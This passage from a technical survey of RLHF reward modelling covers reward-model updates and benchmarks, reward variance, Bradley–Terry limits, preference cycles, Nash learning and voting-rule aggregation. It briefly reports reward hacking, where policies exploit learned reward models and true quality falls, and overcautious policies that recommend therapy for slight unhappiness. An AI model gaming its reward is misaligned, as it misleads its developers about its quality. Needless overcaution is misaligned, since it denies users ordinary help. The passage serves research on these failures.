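so movement along $u$ no longer affects the score. With several directions, the method removes the part of $w$ that lies in the space they span. Any useful information about quality along those directions is lost too. The paper tested eight open scalar reward models on examples of reward hacking, including some from law and compliance, and found severe failures in particular categories.

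Targeted fixes depend on developers knowing which flaw to look for. Zhang and colleagues found that leading defences performed poorly when test data differed from the reward model's training data, as happens when a policy moves away from its starting point. Their method, which trains jointly on preferences and attribute ratings, helped in these tests.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

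Collecting new labels deals with the cause of the problem more directly. Anthropic did this in 2022, updating its reward models and policies about once a week. Crowdworkers compared responses from the latest policies, and the company added these comparisons to its existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected comparisons of responses from several checkpoints and earlier rounds at once.

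*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a controlled test of the method. Anthropic trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models, and another on the same number divided equally among early models, best-of-N sampling and policies trained with reinforcement learning. It then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture, so the improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

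Better responses are also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on responses from the early models, 70% on those from best-of-N sampling and 67% on those from the later policies. A reward model can therefore become less accurate during training even if developers keep updating it.

New labels help only if they show what a good response looks like. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful of two responses, so that the company could explore the model's weaknesses. The reward model learned what to avoid but was trained on few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Policies trained against it learned to overreact to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest unhappiness. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data,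 while their helpfulness still had room to improve. Anthropic partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated updates. If developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

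$$\beta d\log k.$$

Going from one round to four adds $1.39\,\beta d$, and going from four to 16 adds the same amount again. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first was near the initial policy. Anthropic's falling accuracy figures suggest this is too optimistic.

Of the defences here, fresh labels have the strongest evidence from human judges, but they cost the most. Apple collected such labels for its 2024 pipeline, using responses from its latest models. Amazon avoided the cost by using a fixed public reward model, but relying on a fixed model makes a short final stage and separate checks more important.

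### Testing a reward model before training

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it picks the better response in pairs it was not trained on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this test harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

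The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part, "ties", has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could train the policy to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it trains the policy to avoid wrong answers.

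The table gives some of the 2025 results.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Skywork's earlier Gemma 2 27B model | 75.8 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 82.6 |

Amazon used the Qwen3 model for Rufus-Air and found during training that it could not reliably judge complex constraints. This fits with the Qwen3 model's earlier benchmark score of 50.0 on precise instructions.

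Malik and colleagues also trained reward models. Some improved with a second pass over the data, and eight of the best 18 were trained for two passes. Stopping after one pass, as OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA do, is therefore a sensible default, but developers can test a second pass on their own data.

### How well the tests predict results

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores selected better answers to code and mathematics problems. This is unsurprising, because a reward model picks the best response from a fixed set in both best-of-N sampling and the benchmarks.

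Benchmark scores are much weaker predictors of results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training.

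In Malik and colleagues' experiments, results depended on whether the reward model and the policy had a common origin. The policy came from Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. Reward models built on Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The researchers recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the published reward model directly.

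Contrary to this advice, Amazon used a reward model built on Qwen3 to train a policy built on GLM. The gains on Arena-Hard show that such a pairing can work. A reward model built on GLM might have done better, but there is no published comparison. The PPO experiments used only one starting policy, so it is also unclear how general the effect of a common origin is.

Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses should be more informative than testing it on a public benchmark. A small training run is better still, because it also shows whether the reward model gives the policy enough to learn from.

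### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect through *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt.

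Suppose one reward model scores three responses 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the responses identically. If training subtracts the average of the other two rewards from each reward, as Apple's method does, the best response gets +0.75 under the first model and +0.015 under the second, a training signal 50 times weaker.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is eight times smaller, the bound doubles. It applies to true quality as well as the score, and it holds however accurate the reward model is.

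Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance, so the researchers first put all reward models on the same scale. Even then, a reward model may score good responses far above terrible ones but give nearly equal scores to everything the current policy is likely to write. Training with the same reward model can therefore improve one policy quickly and another slowly.

For their main experiment, they treated the open reward model ArmoRM as the true measure of quality and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The learned reward models differed in how much of their training data came from this policy. They also compressed ArmoRM's own scores, reducing the gaps between them but keeping their ranking. The table shows five of the seven rewards they compared.

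| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half the data from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, no data from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training against the compressed scores improved true quality much more slowly than training against less accurate reward models. In the first few epochs (passes over the prompts), training against a learned reward model could improve true quality more than training against ArmoRM. With longer training, however, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

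After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of response, correlated at −0.40, partly because the comparison included the deliberately compressed scores. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough because the comparison included only a few reward models, but they support checking both properties on the policy that developers intend to train.

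High variance alone does not ensure that true quality improves. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

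GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets low variance but amplifies noise. Amazon saw this drawback in Rufus-Air's search stage, where an LLM judge supplied the reward. In a group of 16 responses with one success, the success received an adjusted value of 3.75 whether its reward was 1.0 or 0.1 higher than the others'. Amazon compared two runs that differed only in this division. The run without it scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation, with scores from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the other run.

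## Preferences that no single score can represent

Some patterns of human judgment do not fit any set of scores. More data and better training can bring a reward model's scores closer to people's judgments, but they cannot remove this mismatch.

### What a scalar score assumes

Giving each response a number ranks all the responses to a prompt. This assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two responses, one is better or they are tied. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

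The Bradley–Terry model adds an assumption about strength. If A beats B with probability $p$, the log-odds of that win are $\ell_{AB} = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and the model sets them equal to the difference between the two scores. Log-odds therefore add up along any chain of comparisons:

$$\ell_{AC} = \ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC}.$$

If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model gives each comparison log-odds of about 1. The log-odds add, so the model has to predict that A beats C 88% of the time.

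If scores reproduce the preference probabilities exactly, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to zero, because $\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} = \ell_{AC}$ and $\ell_{CA} = -\ell_{AC}$. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) also states the converse, so such scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If the data cover every pair, checking the loops of three is enough.

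Preferences can fail this cycle test without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.41 because A beats C less often than the 69% implied by Bradley–Terry. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives a more extreme example. A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time and C beats A 49% of the time. A still comes first and C last, yet the sum is 9.15. In a true cycle where each response beats the next 51% of the time, the sum is only 0.12.

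Passing the test does not show that the scores measure quality, because the log-odds still add up if annotators favour a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison.

### Three raters and no best response

Suppose three people rank three responses to the same prompt:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

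The log-odds of each majority preference are $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so they sum to 2.08 around the loop. Because the three responses are in symmetrical positions, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives them all the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair, but the true probability of the majority preference is 67%. The average loss per comparison is 0.693 nats for the Bradley–Terry fit and 0.637 nats for a model with the true probabilities, a difference of 0.082 bits.

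An incomplete dataset can hide the problem. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 fit the data perfectly. These scores predict that A beats C 80% of the time, although two of the three raters prefer C. If the dataset left out the comparison of B and C instead, C would score highest. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same paradox to show that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

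### What the fitted score means when the test fails

Training produces scores whether or not the preferences pass the test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what those scores are. Apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

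where $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the true probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and the KL divergence compares it with the predicted one. The average runs over pairs in proportion to how often they appear in the data. The fitted score is therefore the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the preferences, and it is closest on the pairs that annotators compared most often.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a related result. If a single policy wrote both responses in every pair, the fitted scores correctly predict each response's average win rate against that policy, even where they get individual pairs wrong. A different policy would change those averages, and therefore the scores. So when a company collects new comparisons for an updated policy, the score gap between two old responses can change even though nobody's preferences have. *Beyond RLHF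 and NLHF* (2025) proves that ranking by fitted score gives the same order as the Borda rule, a voting rule based on average win rates that the next section discusses.

Average win rates can put the wrong response first even when every majority is right. Xing's explanation is that annotators have limited attention. In this account the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that annotators would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention they give to it, and $\eta$ is any tendency unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first response. If attention is the same for all pairs and $\eta$ is zero, the scores are only stretched or shrunk. If it varies, the log-odds usually stop adding up.

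Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. With attention of 2 for B against C, 0.4 for A against B and 0.2 for A against C, equally frequent comparisons give these results:

| Comparison | True difference | Share of annotators who choose correctly | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
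| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

A narrowly beats both B and C, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses narrowly to A but beats C easily, for an average of 64%. The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so a policy trained on them would learn to prefer B to A.

An even split between annotators can mean that two responses are equally good or that the difference is hard to see, as with a subtle factual error in a fluent response. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate quality, attention and unrelated tendencies, however large the dataset. Even when attention, $\beta$, is known, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows roughly as $1/\beta^2$ at low attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples it. Helping annotators notice differences should therefore be worth more than collecting extra labels. Consistent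 with this, Skywork's annotators improved its reward model much more when they could use search engines and language models.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which Bradley–Terry holds by construction. If winners come from one distribution of responses, $p_+$, and losers come independently from another, $p_-$, the exact score is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A developer can create preference data by always marking a strong model's response as better than a weak model's. A response that the strong model is three times as likely to write as the weak model then gets a score of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. These scores fit the data perfectly, but they measure which model probably wrote the response, and style can indicate that as well as quality can.

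### Nash learning from human feedback

One alternative is to predict comparisons directly, without scoring each response. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, train a *preference model*, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can give 67% for all three pairs in the Condorcet example. Generative judges that compare two responses at once, covered in a later section, can also represent preferences that no single score can.

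Without a score to maximise, the quality of a policy depends on what it competes against. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the average probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$. Nash learning treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a policy and are paid according to how often their responses win. The solution is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

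the policy that does best against its worst opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

In the three-rater example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Any response wins half its comparisons against this mixture, while a policy that always gave A would lose 67% of the time to one that always gave C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this solution a *maximal lottery*. If one response beats every other by a majority, the solution always gives that response, so in the example with limited attention it picks A, whereas Bradley–Terry ranks B above A.

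Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly to small changes in the population. Suppose the three types of annotator make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the population. A now has a slightly higher average win rate than B or C, so a policy trained only to maximise the Bradley–Terry score would always give A, although 66% of annotators prefer C to A. If the second type had the extra 1% instead, the score-maximising policy would always give B. The Nash policy would barely change between the two cases. In the first, it would give A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time.

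But the usual KL penalty removes most of this contrast. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time and $\beta$ in the training objective is 0.1, the score-trained policy gives A about 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%. This result depends on the reference model's even split.

Munos and colleagues introduce Nash-MD, an algorithm for finding the equilibrium. Each step blends the current policy with the reference model and uses the blend as the opponent. To get the next policy, the algorithm multiplies the blend's probability for each response $y$ by $e^{\eta P(y \succ \text{opponent})}$, where $\eta$ now sets the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ added to the game, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ steps is at most $8/\big(\tau^2(T+1)\big)$. This bound applies to policies that store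 a separate probability for each response. For a language model, they used an approximate version in which the reward is the preference probability minus one half, less a KL term.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD policy beat a policy trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the unchanged starting model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy, so the choice of opponent in training matters a great deal. Munos and colleagues do not claim the experiment shows that Nash-MD is superior, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

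### When scores mislead although Bradley–Terry holds

Munos and colleagues also show that maximising the average score can conflict with maximising the chance of winning, even when the scores fit the preferences perfectly. If three responses have scores of 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, the second beats the first 90% of the time and the third 82% of the time, so an unconstrained policy should always give the second under either objective.

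Now suppose that the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. It can give the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, for an average score of 0.73, or always give the third, for a score of 0.69. The mixture scores higher on average, but the third response beats it 50.5% of the time. This can happen because a large lead in score raises the average a lot but can't raise the chance of winning above 100%.

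Real training has no such fixed ratio, but a strong KL penalty has a similar effect because it penalizes some mixtures of responses much more than others. The example shows that the two objectives can differ, not that the win rate is the better one, and the difference here is only half a percentage point above an even split.

### The General Preference Model

A preference model that reads two responses together takes a lot of compute on large groups. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 runs, while a scalar reward model needs 64. The pairwise model's output can also depend on the order of the two responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response once and turns it into a vector (a short list of numbers) instead of a single score.

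With two numbers per response, the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$s_{ij} = \lambda\,(v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}),$$

where $v_{i1}$ and $v_{i2}$ are the numbers for response $i$, and $\lambda$ is a scale that depends on the prompt. Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order cannot affect the verdict. Larger models use several such pairs of numbers and add up the results.

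The GPM fixes each vector's length at 1, so a response represented by two numbers is a point on a circle. Then $s_{ij} = \lambda\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$, where $\theta$ is the point's angle. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° gives $s = 0.87\lambda$ for A over B, B over C and C over A. At $\lambda = 0.8$, $s$ is 0.69, which reproduces the 67% majorities in the three-rater example. If the vectors could have any length, setting the second number to 1 for every response would reduce the formula to a difference between two scores, as in Bradley–Terry.

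Zhang and colleagues trained GPMs and Bradley–Terry models on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. On RewardBench, the GPM averaged 82.3 against 74.9 for Bradley–Terry when both used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 91.9 against 90.6 when both used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The GPM scores are the best from four vector sizes. They also built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for attributes such as honesty and helpfulness. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. The GPM predicted all the held-out comparisons correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% of them. This confirms that the GPM can learn cycles, but because these cycles were artificial, it doesn't show that human preferences contain them.

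Results for trained policies were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses, policies trained with the GPM had higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. After a correction for length, the GPM policies had lower win rates in 10 of the 12. In one case, the GPM policy's responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry policy. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long responses.

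The GPM's advantage in accuracy also shrank on RewardBench 2, a harder test. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both models on a version of the same Skywork data. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Bradley–Terry scored 70.1, and the GPM scored 70.1 or 69.7 depending on the vector size.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the two-number GPM cannot represent a response that is clearly better than three others that form a cycle. A response on the circle beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so no position beats A, B and C when they are evenly spaced. Using more numbers helps, but for any fixed vector size there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member.

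Their hybrid model adds a scalar score to the GPM:

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic part}.$$

A response with a high enough $r$ then beats every member of a cycle. The best version scored 70.95 with the Llama model, 0.85 points above Bradley–Terry, and 57.6 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 1.7 points above Bradley–Terry. Sampling error on this benchmark is about one point, so the gains are uncertain.

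Even a real gain would not prove that the data contain cycles. In theory, the extra vectors should average to zero and capture only the cyclic part, but in the trained Gemma model they did not average to zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may also have captured part of the ordinary ranking. If so, they could help simply by making the model more flexible.

### Is the right order enough?

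A Bradley–Terry model can get probabilities wrong and still be useful. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model used to improve responses only needs to rank them correctly. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as squaring positive scores, leaves the best response ranked first. Developers could then treat reward modelling as ordinary classification and train the model to pick the better response, without needing accurate probabilities.

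This is right for best-of-N sampling. It also resolves cases such as the one with three 60% majorities, where the log-odds do not add up but the order is clear. Research on individual choice suggests that such cases are common. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* distinguishes two conditions for a person who usually prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the person to choose X over Z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to do so at least as often as they choose X over Y, and at least as often as they choose Y over Z. Bradley–Terry implies both. There is little evidence that people violate the weak condition, but plenty that they violate the strong one. One person's preferences thus usually have an order, but their strengths often do not add up as Bradley–Terry requires.

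The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores affect both the best policy and the speed of learning.

Bradley–Terry training can also miss the right order when one exists. In the example with limited attention, ranking A above B above C matches all three majorities, but the fitted scores put B first. A method that minimised the number of wrong choices would choose the correct ranking there. When the majorities form a cycle, no method can match all three, because every ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one of them.

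### How often cycles occur

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences unless they contain a Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, in a standard random model of rankings with at least three annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. These results do not settle how common cycles are, and a single cycle among thousands of possible responses may not matter, especially if all the responses in it are poor.

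Elections provide real data on group preferences. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, so an election that has one has no cycle at the top. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service.

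Some elections lack a Condorcet winner only because of ties. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose data also include Formula 1 races and the Tour de France, 86% of elections have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have a candidate who ties at least once but never loses. In the remaining 6%, every candidate loses to some other, so there must be a cycle. Among rankings of cities, the share with such a cycle is 35%. Cycles at the top are therefore rare in political elections but can be common elsewhere, and a choice between chatbot responses may not resemble either.

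The most relevant human data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The analysis split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which has no cyclic part, random variation alone produced an average of 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

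The deviation from Bradley–Terry is thus probably real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. The three-rater example loses 0.082 bits, roughly 60 times the corrected figure. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging a response may take the most attention, but Xing does not claim that inattention caused it.

These votes also rank whole models, each of which wrote many responses to many prompts, and win rates between models can form a cycle even when the responses themselves can be ranked perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the responses are numbers and the higher number always wins. One policy picks 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, another picks 1, 6 or 8, and a third picks 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first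 at the same rate. A single score per response still represents the preferences between responses perfectly. The Arena result is therefore evidence against a single score per language model, but only indirect evidence against a single score per response.

AI judges produce cycles when they compare responses directly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B on two public preference datasets. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports 2.0% for labels from GPT-4o on another dataset. More capable models seem more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle in choices involving questions from Quora. Position bias explains part of this correlation, which weakens to −0.60 when the models with the strongest bias are left out.

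Ordinary labelling errors could explain rates like these. Suppose three responses have a clear order and each of the three comparisons has an independent 25% chance of being mislabelled. The labels will then form a cycle 19% of the time, although the underlying preferences contain none. Completely random labels would form a cycle 25% of the time.

Not all inconsistency in AI choices is noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several consistent rankings predicts language models' choices better than one ranking does. A single judge model can therefore behave like the three raters, applying different rankings on different occasions. Averaging its answers reduces random error but can leave in place a cycle that comes from combining the rankings.

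Most human preference datasets cannot reveal cycles. Many contain only two responses per prompt, so there is no cycle to check for. When one annotator ranks several responses, as for InstructGPT, the ranking rules out a cycle. Some labels from web forums also rule out cycles because they always follow the order of the comments' scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) describes a large dataset from Reddit and Stack Exchange that treats one comment as better than another if it has a higher score despite being posted later.

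Measuring preference loops directly would require at least three responses to each prompt and many independent judgments of every pair. Telling a 55% majority from an even split takes roughly 400 votes per pair, or 1,200 for the three pairs in a loop of three responses.

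## One score for people who disagree

When annotators want different things, a reward model has to combine their labels into a single ranking, even if each annotator is consistent and the majority preferences contain no cycles. The Bradley–Terry loss does this by a specific voting rule, whether or not the developer intended to use one.

The reward model's input includes a prompt and a response, but not who labelled the pair or which instructions the labeller followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information *hidden context*. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which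 helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on it.

### The Borda count

In an election with three candidates, the Borda count gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the third. For responses, the equivalent is the average chance of winning a comparison:

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} P(y\succ y'),$$

where $N$ is the number of responses and $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of labels that favour $y$ over $y'$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. They assume unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a network that can give any response any score.

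The result follows from the loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, so

$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y').$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$ when it is compared once with each other response, and the right side is the actual average number of wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins on average must have the higher score.

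Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. If a response gets one point each time an annotator prefers it to another response, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although three of the five annotators rank A first. One could defend this result, since no annotator ranks B last.

The Borda count also rewards dishonest labels. If the three annotators who prefer A claim that B is the worst response, A still gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so A wins. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a product might.

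### When strength of preference matters

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer response A and gain 1 from getting it instead of B, while 40% strongly prefer B and gain 10 from getting it instead of A. If everyone labels according to their own preference, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry score gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in A's favour. Averaged over all users, however, B's advantage is $0.4\times10 = 4.0$ and A's is $0.6\times1 = 0.6$. A policy that starts with even odds and is trained on this score with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would give A 98% of the time.

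This result depends on error-free labels. Suppose instead that users choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their gains as log-odds. Those who prefer A then choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B almost always choose B. As a result, A wins 44% of comparisons, and B's score is 0.25 higher. Random choices carry some information about the strength of preferences, but raising the gain of those who prefer B from 10 to 100 would hardly change the labels, because they already choose B almost every time.

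Averages like these assume that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could establish such a comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies a questionable unit because it treats people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences, so a careful annotator would count for more than a hasty one with the same values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

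The Borda count uses each person's own ranking of the responses, so it does not compare how strongly different people prefer a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without error, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across their rankings. A person's top-ranked response therefore counts the same whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. A response's percentile also depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

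*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first, even with unlimited data.

In another of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones.

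| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda points, error-free choices | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity because the Borda count favours the medium summary, which has the lowest average. But that summary is also the only one that gives every type of user something, so a developer who cared most about the worst-off users would choose it too.

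Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average utility when deviations from that average have the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. Independent errors of judgment can satisfy this condition, but a lasting preference for short responses does not, because it changes a person's view of all short responses together.

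### Two voting axioms

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, tests voting rules against axioms, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score.
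- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should produce that ranking.

The Borda count can violate the second property. For the five annotators above, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the scores put B first. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality when the network can give each response any score.

Ge and colleagues study a more restricted case. Each response has a fixed list of features, and both the annotators' preferences and the reward are weighted sums of those features. They prove that Bradley–Terry training can then violate both axioms, even when every annotator gives a complete ranking. The same holds for a broad family of other convex losses.

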